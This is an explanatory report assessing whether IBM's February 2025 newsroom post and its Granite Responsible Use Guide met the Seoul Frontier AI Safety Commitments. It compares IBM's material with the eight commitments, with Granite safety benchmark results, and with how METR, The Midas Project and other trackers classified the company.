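# IBM's Response to the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

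## What IBM promised at Seoul in May 2024

Three days before the February 2025 Paris AI summit, IBM published a newsroom post titled *Trustworthy AI at scale: IBM's AI Safety and Governance Framework*. In 2025, the evaluation nonprofit METR, which keeps a public list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, did not count the post as a safety framework for severe risks.

IBM had promised such a framework nine months earlier, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). These are voluntary promises that the UK and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024. Each company that signed agreed to publish a document on how it handles severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack.

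### The summit and the signatories

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was the second in a series of government meetings on AI, after the one Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Washington think tank CSIS called it a "mini summit" in *The AI Seoul Summit*. Heads of government met online on the first day, and digital ministers met in Seoul on the second.

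The hosts announced the companies' commitments on the first day. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the 16 original signatories. Nine were American: IBM, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, the day of IBM's post. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai.

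Christina Montgomery, then IBM's Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, commented in the government's announcement. She said IBM believed in "effective regulation coupled with corporate accountability" and was proud to continue its commitment to safe and responsible development. She did not mention thresholds or a forthcoming framework. Inflection AI, by contrast, said in its comment that it looked forward to discussing its own safety framework in France.

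IBM also signed a second document that week, which is easy to confuse with the first. Fourteen companies, including IBM and Google, agreed to the Seoul AI Business Pledge on 22 May, according to TRT World's *Top AI firms pledge 'responsible' tech development*. The pledge contains general promises to minimise risks and support research on responsible AI. IBM has since listed it among "voluntary but non-binding commitments". The promise to publish a safety framework is in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

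Companies could follow an existing format. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and the first company policy followed that September. Before Seoul, the UK government's guidance for developers, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, had also recommended that companies set risk thresholds in advance. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, traces the Seoul text to the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. IBM therefore had three existing frameworks to draw on and almost nine months to write its own.

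### The deadline and the lack of an enforcer

The signatories promised to publish their frameworks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". That meeting, the AI Action Summit, opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) also treats as the deadline. The government's announcement exempted only companies that had already published a framework.

The commitments are not legally binding. They carry no penalty, and they give no regulator or other body the power to inspect a company, judge its framework or rule that it missed the deadline. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the government's announcement but added that regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. For its news report *AI Seoul Summit*, Computer Weekly asked the UK technology ministry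 when it would push for mandatory commitments. A spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and gave no date.

There was already some reason to doubt that voluntary promises would hold. According to Computer Weekly, Politico reported in April 2024 that four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, but three had yet to provide access.

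In practice, enforcement has meant public criticism. In August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without key safety information (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20 signatories as having failed to honour the promise to publish.

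### The eight commitments

The document groups eight numbered commitments under three outcomes. Commitments I to V cover managing risk, VI covers accountability inside the company, and VII and VIII cover openness to outsiders. The wording below follows AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the full text.

**I. Risk assessment.** Signatories assess the risks of their models across the lifecycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what each model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work against foreseeable use and misuse. They should also consider evaluations by their own staff and, where appropriate, by independent evaluators and their home government, which for IBM is the United States government.

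**II. Thresholds.** Each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It then checks whether a model has crossed them and how close it is. The company should seek input from trusted actors, respect the international agreements its home government has joined, explain how it chose the thresholds, and give specific examples of intolerable situations.

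A note to the text allows companies to base thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other factors, but "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". A general statement that a company will not tolerate catastrophic misuse would fail this test, because nobody could measure a model against it. A simple number is not enough either. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found wide agreement among experts that training compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risks.

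**III. Mitigations.** Companies explain how they will identify and apply measures that keep risks within the thresholds, such as changing how the system behaves and putting strong security around unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the model.

**IV. Processes at the threshold.** Companies set out in advance what they will do if a model reaches or passes a threshold. They continue to develop and deploy it only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can keep it there, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Signatories had to write down a response but had considerable freedom in choosing it, because experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* did not agree on what companies should do after a breach.

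**V. Investment.** Signatories promise to keep investing in their ability to carry out the first four commitments. This includes checking whether their mitigations remain adequate and contributing to best practice, international standards and the underlying science.

**VI. Internal accountability.** Companies develop and continuously review their governance frameworks and assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to the work. A large company with an established ethics or compliance office can meet much of this commitment with its existing structures.

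**VII. Public transparency.** Companies agree to tell the public how they are implementing commitments I to VI. They may withhold implementation details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share these details with trusted actors such as their home government. The promise to publish a framework, made separately in the document's opening paragraph, has no such exception.

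**VIII. Outside actors.** Companies commit to explain "how, if at all" governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their framework and their adherence to it. Because of the words "if at all", a company could comply by stating that nobody outside takes part.

The signatories also affirmed a separate list of current best practices, none of which requires a company to set a risk threshold. The list includes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), rewards for outsiders who report vulnerabilities, tools that help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, and public reports on what models can and cannot do.

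The eight commitments do not specify where thresholds must be set. An early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, called the placement of thresholds and the sufficiency of mitigations "absolutely crucial", but conceded that both are hard to write into a commitment. It also warned that a company could publish a basically meaningless policy without people noticing. The Seoul text therefore sets a low bar in one respect, because a framework must include thresholds to have all the required parts, but those thresholds can be weak.

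### The definition of frontier AI

References to models and systems in the eight commitments "pertain to frontier AI models or systems only", according to a note at the end of the text. The note defines frontier AI as highly capable, general-purpose AI that can handle many different kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

This definition is relative, so a model that qualifies one year may no longer qualify the next, even if the model has not changed. The note contains no list of models, performance score or figure for computing power, and it names no one to decide borderline cases.

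The text also does not specify what a signatory must do if none of its models qualifies as frontier AI. On a narrow reading, such a company has nothing to assess and no threshold to set, but on a broader reading it must still publish a framework, because the opening paragraph names each organisation and commits it to publishing one. The difference matters for IBM because it is debatable whether its models count as frontier AI.

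### What a compliant paragraph would contain

The companies' text does not define severe risk. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union came closer to a definition on the summit's second day, in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that severe risks could arise if a model were able to evade human oversight or "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons.

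Using the biological case, a hypothetical developer could meet commitments II to IV with a paragraph like this:

> A model reaches our biological threshold if novices who use it complete at least twice as many steps of a harmless laboratory exercise as novices who use only a search engine. We run this test during training and again before release, and we treat a ratio of 1.5 as a warning. We chose these levels with advice from our home government and outside biosecurity specialists, and we publish their reasoning in an annex. For example, a model that could guide an untrained person through producing a dangerous pathogen would be intolerable. At the warning level, we remove hazardous material from the training data, train the model to refuse related requests and restrict access to its weights. Our chief risk officer then orders a new test with these safeguards in place. If the ratio is still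 two or more, we do not release the model. If no safeguard brings it below two, we stop developing it.

The numbers are invented, and the Seoul text prescribes none. Their exact values matter less than the fact that an outsider could check them. The ratio of two is the threshold that commitment II calls for, and the warning level shows how close a model has come to it. The consultation, the published reasoning and the example cover most of the rest of that commitment. The changes to the training data, the refusals and the restricted access are the mitigations under commitment III. The last three sentences describe the process under commitment IV, in which a named person orders the new test and the company uses the result to decide whether to release, withhold or abandon the model.

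A company could write many pages about ethics boards, data quality and bias testing without including any of these elements. It would have described its governance but not said when it would refuse to release a model.

### IBM as a model developer

IBM is an American technology company that sells software, hardware and consulting, mainly to other organisations. It develops Granite, a family of language models mainly for business use. IBM says its AI customers are governments and companies in areas such as financial services, telecommunications and healthcare.

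IBM releases Granite models openly, so anyone can download the weights and run or adapt the models. It has also released companion models that detect risks in prompts and responses, under the Apache 2.0 licence, for research and commercial use. IBM argues that open models attract more scrutiny, so outsiders are more likely to find and fix vulnerabilities.

For an openly released model, the tests and the decision under Seoul commitment IV have to come before publication, because IBM cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, and those users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can still add safeguards or withdraw access if a danger appears later.

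## What IBM published in February 2025

*Trustworthy AI at scale* is a newsroom article of about 900 words that IBM published on 7 February 2025. IBM first says that it signed the Seoul commitments, then promises "more details" about how its AI governance framework and company culture support responsible AI and align with "the Seoul commitments' core objectives".

The claim is narrower than the post's title suggests. The title refers to "IBM's AI Safety and Governance Framework", but IBM did not publish a separate document of that name with the post. The downloadable document is a guide to the responsible use of IBM's Granite models, released in October 2024. The words "severe" and "threshold" do not appear in the post.

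### Ethics and data governance

The post starts with three foundations of IBM's approach: its Principles for Trust and Transparency, its Pillars of Trustworthy AI and its AI Ethics Governance Framework. The principles are that AI should augment human intelligence, that data and insights belong to their creator, and that new technology must be transparent and explainable. The five pillars are explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy. These are general values, and none of them limits the capabilities a model may have.

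The governance framework gives people the job of applying these values. In an article from late 2023, several months before the Seoul summit, IBM described four roles:

- The Policy Advisory Committee, a group of senior leaders, oversees the AI Ethics Board and helps to set the company's strategy and risk tolerance.
- The AI Ethics Board draws members from different disciplines and runs a central process for reviewing and deciding ethics questions about IBM's policies, research, products and services.
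- "Focal points" in each business unit identify concerns, reduce the risks of individual projects and refer cases to the Board where necessary.
- An informal network of employees promotes the principles within their own teams.

The Board is the most important of these for the Seoul commitments because it is a standing body that takes part in decisions. Its co-chairs in September 2024 were Francesca Rossi, IBM's global leader for AI ethics, and Christina Montgomery, who had commented for IBM when it signed the commitments. IBM now calls it the Responsible Technology Board.

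According to IBM, the Board also assesses "use cases that raise potential ethical concerns". A use case is a particular application, such as a bank's chatbot. The Seoul commitments concern the model itself. Once IBM has released a model's weights, the model may have thousands of applications that IBM never sees. IBM does not say in the post or the guide whether the Board must approve a Granite model before release, or on what grounds it could refuse.

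The post then turns to the Integrated Governance Program, which helps IBM trace where its data and models come from. *Accelerating innovation through centralized AI governance*, a 2025 IBM case study, describes the programme as a single view of all the data and models IBM builds and uses. IBM estimates that new data standards under the programme helped cut clearance time by 58% for third-party data and 62% for its own data. These figures do not show whether IBM assesses models for severe risks.

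### The Responsible Use Guide

IBM's *Responsible Use Guide* gives the most detailed account of the company's safety work. It is a 20-page document for executives, product managers and developers who want to use open models in business. IBM (2024) linked to it in the press release for Granite 3.0 on 21 October 2024. The guide does not mention the Seoul commitments.

Granite 3.0 is a family of small models. The largest has 8 billion parameters (weights) and can run on a single graphics processor. IBM describes its work on these models in four steps.

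Step 1 is data preparation. IBM records the source, owner, licence and geographic origin of each dataset, and excludes websites known to contain pirated material. Staff must then put the dataset through a legal and governance review before adding it to the training data. IBM also filters out hateful, abusive and profane text, as well as malware in code. *Granite 3.0 Language Models* (2024), the technical paper the guide refers readers to, explains that a detector scores the text and IBM removes documents that score above a set cut-off. The guide describes no equivalent filter for hazardous biological or chemical material.

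Step 2 is training and alignment. The model first learns to continue text, and then learns from example prompts and answers to follow instructions. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which a separate reward model scores its answers and training favours those with higher scores.

Part of this training teaches the model to handle harmful requests. IBM staff contribute sample requests with suitable responses, which IBM uses to generate many more examples. According to *Granite 3.0 Language Models*, safety examples made up 1% of the data for instruction training and 30% for the later alignment stage.

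Step 3 is model evaluation and vulnerability screening. IBM tests saved versions of a model during training, starting with a quick check and ending with a full evaluation that includes harmfulness, robustness and privacy. Selected employees look for weaknesses in unreleased versions inside a restricted environment, and volunteers from across the company also contribute. An outside company runs automated attacks on Granite models. In the guide, IBM does not name this company or publish its findings.

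Step 4 is continuous feedback. IBM collects reports about its models, ranks them by priority and uses them to make improvements, including to safety. The same process handles requests for new knowledge and skills.

The guide also introduces Granite Guardian, the companion models that check prompts and responses for risks. (IBM misnames them "Granite Guardium" in the February post.) They output "yes" or "no" to indicate whether a text contains a given harm, such as social bias, profanity, violence, sexual content or an attempt to bypass a model's safeguards. The standard list of harms does not include weapons or malware, but users can define extra categories. IBM recommends several layers of protection because "there will always be risk", but the people who deploy an openly released model decide whether to add them.

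### The tests and their results

The guide names IBM's safety tests but does not report scores from them. It describes three sets of questions that IBM has released for anyone to use. AttaQ contains 1,402 adversarial questions on subjects such as violence, deception and substance abuse. ProvoQ has 2,705 provocative questions about stigmatised minorities, and SocialStigmaQA has roughly 10,000 prompts that test for social bias.

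The scores are in the technical paper, *Granite 3.0 Language Models*, which compares the 8-billion-parameter Granite model with models of similar size from Meta and Mistral on several safety benchmarks. The two benchmarks below use other AI models to judge how safely a model responds to harmful prompts. Higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Granite 3.0 8B | Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | Mistral 7B |
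|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SALAD-Bench | 21,318 | 95.30 | 90.51 | 74.41 |
| ALERT | 14,763 | 98.89 | 99.05 | 96.48 |

IBM deserves credit for publishing these comparisons, including the one in which Meta's model did slightly better. IBM (2024) also claimed "industry-leading robustness" on AttaQ, but that result is weaker evidence because IBM created the benchmark.

High scores on these tests show that a model usually responds safely to harmful requests, but the tests do not measure how much the model could help an attacker who has retrained it to stop refusing. Any assessment of severe risk from open models has to include that measurement.

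IBM also gave the models 15 cybersecurity tasks, such as matching security alerts to known attack techniques and answering questions from a professional certification. Granite 3.0 8B averaged 70.28 and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 63.70. *Granite 3.0 Language Models* presents this as a strength for business customers. Knowledge of attacks helps defenders but can also help attackers, and IBM does not identify a score at which it would become a concern.

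The guide's only table of measurements for Granite covers energy use. IBM estimates that training the largest model took 832,102 GPU-hours and 640.6 megawatt-hours of electricity. IBM also says it may cap the resources for future training to stay within energy or emissions limits, which is the only cap on a training run that it discusses in the guide.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

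IBM sorts the safety examples from step 2 into seven categories:

1. malicious use, including illegal activities and violent extremism;
2. system risks, such as security failures;
3. information hazards, meaning sensitive and personal information;
4. discrimination;
5. societal risks, such as disinformation and voter suppression;
6. interactions between people and chatbots, including self-harm and harm to children; and
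7. undesirable requests involving images or other media.

Biological and chemical weapons could fall under malicious use, but IBM does not name them.

An appendix to the guide lists 39 risks in more detail. Seven concern intellectual property. Only one, "Dangerous use (e.g., creating plans to develop weapons or malware)", refers to weapons. IBM does not say there how it tests for this risk or what level of it would be unacceptable. The guide does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons by name.

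The guide links to the AI Risk Atlas, an online catalogue of risks, which has slightly more detail. Its entry on this subject, *Dangerous use*, gives AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological attacks as examples from press reports. The entry says developers must carefully evaluate and properly govern a model with this potential, but it gives no test or threshold. IBM last updated the entry on 7 February 2025, the day of the post.

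The Atlas serves a different purpose from a Seoul framework. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), a paper on the catalogue and its software tools, explains that IBM's business customers use it to think through the risks of their own systems. They can also add risks to the catalogue. The Atlas helps an organisation decide which risks to look for, but the organisation decides how much risk is acceptable.

Neither the post nor the guide covers loss of control, meaning a model that evades human oversight. The closest reference is "value misalignment", which IBM lists as an example of a core safety issue. In the appendix, the risks under "value alignment" are mainly false and toxic output, and the only risk under "human agency" is misinformation. The gap is notable because IBM expects Granite models to underlie future AI agents, which carry out tasks with less human direction.

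### The case for open models

After describing the guide, IBM argues that everyone can benefit from AI only if its future is open. It reasons that the science of AI safety is still developing, so a broad community needs to help search for vulnerabilities.

Part of this argument is convincing. Outside researchers can test Granite without asking IBM for access, and other developers can use IBM's question sets and Guardian models on their own systems. A company that offers its model only through a website gives outsiders much less to examine.

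The argument is weaker for severe misuse. When a software company fixes a flaw, users have a reason to install the update. Someone who wants to misuse a model has no such reason and can keep the old copy. Public scrutiny also comes too late to inform the decision to release a model. IBM does not discuss these problems in the post.

The post ends with a list of ten tools and partnerships, which takes up about a third of the text. The list includes InstructLab, a project that lets outsiders contribute improvements to language models, and the AI Alliance, which IBM founded with Meta in December 2023. The Alliance has more than 140 member organisations and a working group on trust and safety. The list also includes the Partnership on AI, university laboratories, methods for reducing bias and standards for recording where data comes from.

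IBM also says Stanford University recognised Granite as one of the world's most transparent language models. Transparency helps outsiders assess a model, but it is not evidence that the model is safe. None of the ten entries mentions a test for severe risks, although the Alliance's working group might contribute to such a test.

### The post and the guide against the eight commitments

The table below compares the post and the guide with the commitments as archived by AGORA. The ratings are this reference's own interpretation. They assume that the commitments apply to Granite, since IBM does not claim in either text that its models fall outside the definition of frontier AI.

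| Commitment | What IBM's texts contain | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| I. Risk assessment | IBM tests models during and after training and uses internal and external red-teaming. It describes no assessment of biological, chemical or loss-of-control risks. | Partly met |
| II. Thresholds | IBM lists risks but gives no level at which any of them would be intolerable. | Absent |
| III. Mitigations | IBM filters data, trains models for safety, controls access to its internal model platform and offers Granite Guardian. It does not connect these measures to a threshold. | Partly met |
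| IV. Processes at the threshold | IBM describes feedback and improvement, but no condition for halting development or withholding a model. | Absent |
| V. Investment | IBM lists research, open tools and work on standards. None of it concerns setting thresholds for severe risks. | Partly met |
| VI. Internal accountability | IBM has an AI Ethics Board and a wider governance framework. It assigns nobody to act when a model crosses a threshold. | Partly met |
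| VII. Public transparency | IBM explains its data, training and testing in detail. It discloses nothing on commitments II and IV. | Partly met |
| VIII. Outside actors | IBM reports that an outside company tests Granite. It does not explain whether outsiders judge its framework or its adherence to it. | Partly met |

The rating for commitment VI is the most open to dispute. IBM's governance structure is well developed and would earn "met" if the commitment required only a structure. But under VI, companies also promised to adhere to commitments I to V, and IBM could not do that without thresholds.

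Commitment III has a similar problem. IBM describes real safeguards, some of which would belong in any safety framework, but without a threshold a reader cannot tell whether they are sufficient. For example, Granite Guardian might catch most violent content and still leave a biological risk that IBM would consider intolerable if it had defined a threshold.

Like the post, the guide states no risk threshold and no stopping rule. It says the Policy Advisory Committee helps set a "risk tolerance", which is the closest it comes to a threshold, but does not state what the tolerance is. The closest it comes to a stopping rule is in step 1, where a training dataset must pass a review before IBM can use it. IBM also mentions an approval process for sharing models between its own teams, but does not give the criteria. It describes no comparable review that a finished model must pass before public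 release.

IBM could have added both elements without creating a new organisation. The committee could have published its tolerance for a few severe risks, the evaluation teams in step 3 could have measured each model against it, and the Board could have had a duty to block the release of any model that exceeded it. The first version might have been short, because IBM's largest Granite 3.0 model had 8 billion parameters. It could have set out the tests IBM ran, explained why the results were far below the threshold and named the result that would trigger a fuller assessment.

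## How trackers judged IBM's document

The Paris summit did not establish whether IBM had kept its promise. According to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, the programme "excluded follow-up" from the companies that had promised frameworks at Seoul.

Outside organisations with no official mandate therefore did the judging. METR catalogued the companies' documents and compared their contents. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. METR's view of IBM is well documented, but the Midas Project's is only partly known.

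### METR's two descriptions

In the December 2025 copy of its list of all 20 signatories, METR credits 12 companies with a published policy and names six that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR puts IBM and Samsung in neither group. It writes that IBM "summarized its existing AI governance practices" without publishing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI.

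METR did not change its view of IBM during 2025. In an early copy of its list, from before Nvidia published its policy, METR counted 11 policies and seven companies without one. It later moved Nvidia to the group with policies but left the sentence about IBM unchanged. METR was still updating the list in 2026, now under the heading *Published company policies*, but the latest known wording on IBM dates from December 2025.

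METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is more favourable to IBM. The March 2025 edition analyses the policies of 12 companies and mentions IBM only in a footnote, where METR writes that other companies, "such as IBM and Samsung", have published "similar documents" in response to the Seoul commitments. The footnote links to IBM's February post, so METR knew of the post when it left IBM out of the 12.

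On its own, the footnote could suggest that IBM did roughly what the other companies did, but the list gives a different impression. METR kept both descriptions in December 2025, so the difference does not reflect a change of mind. They are compatible if "similar" means that IBM wrote its post for the same occasion, not that it covered the same topics. The sentence in the list is the better guide because it describes the content of IBM's text.

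Neither description is a ruling on compliance. METR says that listing a document is not an endorsement, and it does not accuse IBM of breaking a promise.

### The comparison with Cohere and Nvidia

METR looks for nine elements in a policy, but a policy does not need all nine to count. In March 2025, only five companies' policies had them all: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, G42 and Microsoft. Three of the 12 policies, from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, had no capability thresholds.

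This raises a question of fairness. IBM's texts also lack thresholds, yet METR counted those three companies and left IBM out.

Naver's policy is the easiest to distinguish from IBM's post and guide. METR credited it with setting conditions for halting deployment, and it covers loss of control and misuse such as making biochemical weapons. IBM's documents set no such conditions and do not cover loss of control.

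Cohere and Nvidia are closer to IBM. METR credited each with only three elements in March 2025, then raised Cohere to four and Nvidia to five in the December edition. The table below gives the December results. METR did not score IBM, so the last column is this report's assessment of the February post and the *Responsible Use Guide*, using METR's definitions.

| METR's element | Cohere | Nvidia | IBM's post and guide |
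|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | No | No | No |
| Security for model weights | Yes | Yes | Partly. IBM restricts access to unreleased models. |
| Safeguards on deployed models | Yes (new in December) | Yes | Yes. IBM trains models to handle harmful requests and offers Granite Guardian. |
| Conditions for halting deployment | No | No | No |
| Conditions for halting development | No | Yes (new in December) | No |
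| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | No | No | No |
| Timing and frequency of tests | No | No | Partly. IBM tests during training and at the end, but sets no fixed intervals. |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes (new in December) | Partly. IBM has an ethics board, but no severe-risk framework for it to enforce. |
| Plans to update the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes. IBM says it will "continue to evolve its tools and frameworks". |

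Some of these credits are easy to earn. For the last element, METR accepted Cohere's statement that it would update its document as it developed new best practices, and a similar sentence from Naver. IBM's sentence is about as specific. The counts also depend on judgement. METR was still quoting the first published version of Cohere's framework in December, so Cohere's extra credit appears to come from METR interpreting the same text differently.

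On a generous reading, IBM's texts contain about as many elements as Cohere's framework, so the number of elements does not explain why METR treated the two companies differently.

Neither IBM nor Nvidia set a capability threshold, but they cover different risks, which partly explains why trackers judged them differently. Nvidia's document names cyber offence, persuasion, unlawful discrimination at scale, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to METR's December reading, it also has a condition for halting development. IBM's texts have no such condition and name none of those weapons.

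The difference between IBM and Cohere is much smaller. METR notes that Cohere's framework focuses on risks to its business customers. The framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, and METR lists no weapons risk for it. IBM's guide does include plans for weapons or malware among its 39 risks.

At the Paris summit, Sara Hooker, then Cohere's vice president of research, described the company's response to the Seoul commitments. Hersey (2025), in *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*, quotes her as saying that it centred on "privacy and security", along with data and multilingual impact, while other companies were more focused on "maybe more sci fi, long-term risks". IBM, which also sells mainly to organisations, could have described its own post in much the same way.

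The remaining difference between Cohere's and IBM's documents is their form. Cohere published a single document, *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, which it called a first version and said it would revise. IBM published a news post that pointed to principles, committees and a guide that already existed. METR's use of the word "existing" suggests that this difference mattered, although METR gives no rule for what counts as a policy.

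When a company publishes its policy as a single document, outsiders can compare versions and notice if the company weakens it. That is harder with IBM, whose material is spread over a post, a guide and several web pages. But a title and a version number do not make a model safer, and IBM could reasonably complain that METR drew a fine line between it and Cohere. Still, every signatory to the Seoul commitments agreed to set thresholds, so a count that required them would remove Cohere from the list of policies without adding IBM.

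### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Midas Project used a stricter standard. Its executive director, Tyler Johnston, announced its tracker on the forum LessWrong the day the Paris summit opened. The tracker gives each company a letter grade for the quality of its written commitments and, where there is evidence, for how well the company has carried them out. It covers only the 16 original signatories, so Nvidia and the three other companies that joined in February 2025 have no grade.

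The Midas Project announced on 19 February that ten of the 16 companies had not publicly fulfilled all parts of the promise. Six received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives the breakdown as six companies that had fully met the commitments, four that had partly met them and six that had fallen short.

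Publishing a policy was not enough to pass. The Midas Project put Meta among the ten, even though METR says Meta's policy includes thresholds and conditions for halting development and deployment. The Midas Project also found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's. A document with no thresholds was therefore unlikely to pass.

IBM's result is less certain. The Midas Project's press release does not mention IBM. A secondary copy of the tracker lists IBM's commitment as "Unfulfilled", which would put it among the six companies that fell short. Six companies also received an F, so IBM probably did too. This inference rests only on the matching numbers, since neither the press release nor the ITU report states that the two groups are the same.

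It is also unclear whether The Midas Project considered IBM's post, which came out only three days before the tracker. An F could mean that the graders read the post and found it inadequate, or that they did not know about it and recorded that IBM had published nothing. The grade is a second independent judgement of IBM's text only if they read it. METR's sentence clearly refers to the post, so it is better evidence of the post's quality than the tracker's result.

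Johnston told readers, "Don't take the grades too seriously," and called the report card "one opinionated take". He promised to update it as companies released or changed their policies, so a grade from February 2025 reflects only his judgement at that time.

He was also unimpressed by several companies that had published policies. In a separate comment, he criticised Meta for promising security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable". He also criticised Google for saying that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. He asked whether policies with such disclaimers fulfilled the commitment at all, and concluded that they differed mostly in "how vague they can be while claiming to manage risks".

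Lisa Soder, a researcher at the policy organisation Interface, made a similar complaint at the Paris summit. Hersey reports that she objected to phrases such as "we may decide", saying they were not enough for citizens or governments.

These criticisms reduce the difference between IBM and the companies that published frameworks, but do not eliminate it. Meta's policy, for example, describes specific outcomes that Meta considers catastrophic. Under the policy, Meta will stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. Outsiders can argue that this threshold is too high or that the policy has loopholes, but they cannot assess IBM's post in this way because it sets no threshold.

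### Studies that leave IBM out

Later research mostly omits IBM. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). IBM was not among the 12, so it has no score.

The results show that a company had to write little to be included. The median framework scored about 18%, a third of the 54% that a company would score by combining the best existing practice on every criterion. The study also found the commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them. So several of the frameworks that IBM's post failed to match were also weak.

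Exclusion makes IBM harder to assess. Researchers can now compare Amazon with Microsoft, or Cohere with Nvidia, on dozens of specific points, but to include IBM they must first decide which of its scattered pages to treat as its framework.

One paper, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (November 2025), does appear to count IBM, but as one of eight companies that defaulted on the commitments. METR lists six companies without a policy, and the total reaches eight only if IBM and Samsung are added, so the paper probably treats IBM's post as no framework at all. METR's own classification is more precise because it distinguishes companies that published an inadequate document from those that published nothing.

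### Whether Granite was frontier AI

All of these judgements depend on the promise having applied to IBM. The best defence of the company is that it did not. The eight commitments cover only frontier AI, so if Granite was never frontier AI, IBM had no model to test against a threshold, and the trackers faulted it for not regulating something it did not build.

The factual part of this defence is probably right. The largest Granite 3.0 model has 8 billion parameters, while the largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family, released three months earlier, has 405 billion. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but IBM itself compared Granite with models of similar size, not with the leading systems.

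Frontier companies were also reporting a different level of danger. METR cites OpenAI's finding that its o1-preview model could help experts plan how to produce known biological threats. In February 2025, OpenAI also found that models such as its deep research system were, before safeguards, "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with such threats. IBM's guide describes no comparable test of Granite. The evidence that Granite fell short of the frontier is therefore limited to the model's size and IBM's choice of competitors, but IBM's published results contain no evidence against this.

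The legal-sounding part of the defence is weaker, although the text of the commitments gives it some support. In the version reprinted in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, the companies commit to developing "their frontier AI models and systems" responsibly and to demonstrating "how they have achieved this" by publishing a framework. Under a literal reading, a company with no frontier models would have nothing to demonstrate.

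That reading makes IBM's signature hard to explain. There is no sign that Granite was closer to the frontier in May 2024 than in February 2025. If it was outside the definition on both dates, IBM publicly made promises that applied to none of its products. IBM might have signed in case it later built a frontier model, but then writing a framework in advance would have been the natural way to keep those promises.

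IBM's response in February 2025 also counts against the defence. IBM claims no exemption in the post or the guide, and in the post it describes the guide as covering the safety choices "faced by advanced model developers". "Advanced" is a looser word than "frontier", but a company seeking an exemption would be unlikely to use it.

IBM may have made the argument elsewhere, such as in private discussions with the British or South Korean government, but the post was the obvious place for it. IBM could have said in one sentence that it had compared Granite with the leading models, found it well below them and would publish thresholds before releasing anything more capable. Readers could then have checked the claim.

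Magic, a signatory that builds AI for programming, did something similar. It published an *AGI Readiness Policy* that describes the capability levels at which its models would need strong safeguards, and it committed to developing detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before deploying frontier coding models. The policy covered models Magic had yet to release, and METR counts the company among the 12.

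METR has also written *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a sample document for companies in IBM's position. METR describes it as illustrative, not as a recommendation, and it was not part of the Seoul commitments.

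## What IBM has disclosed since

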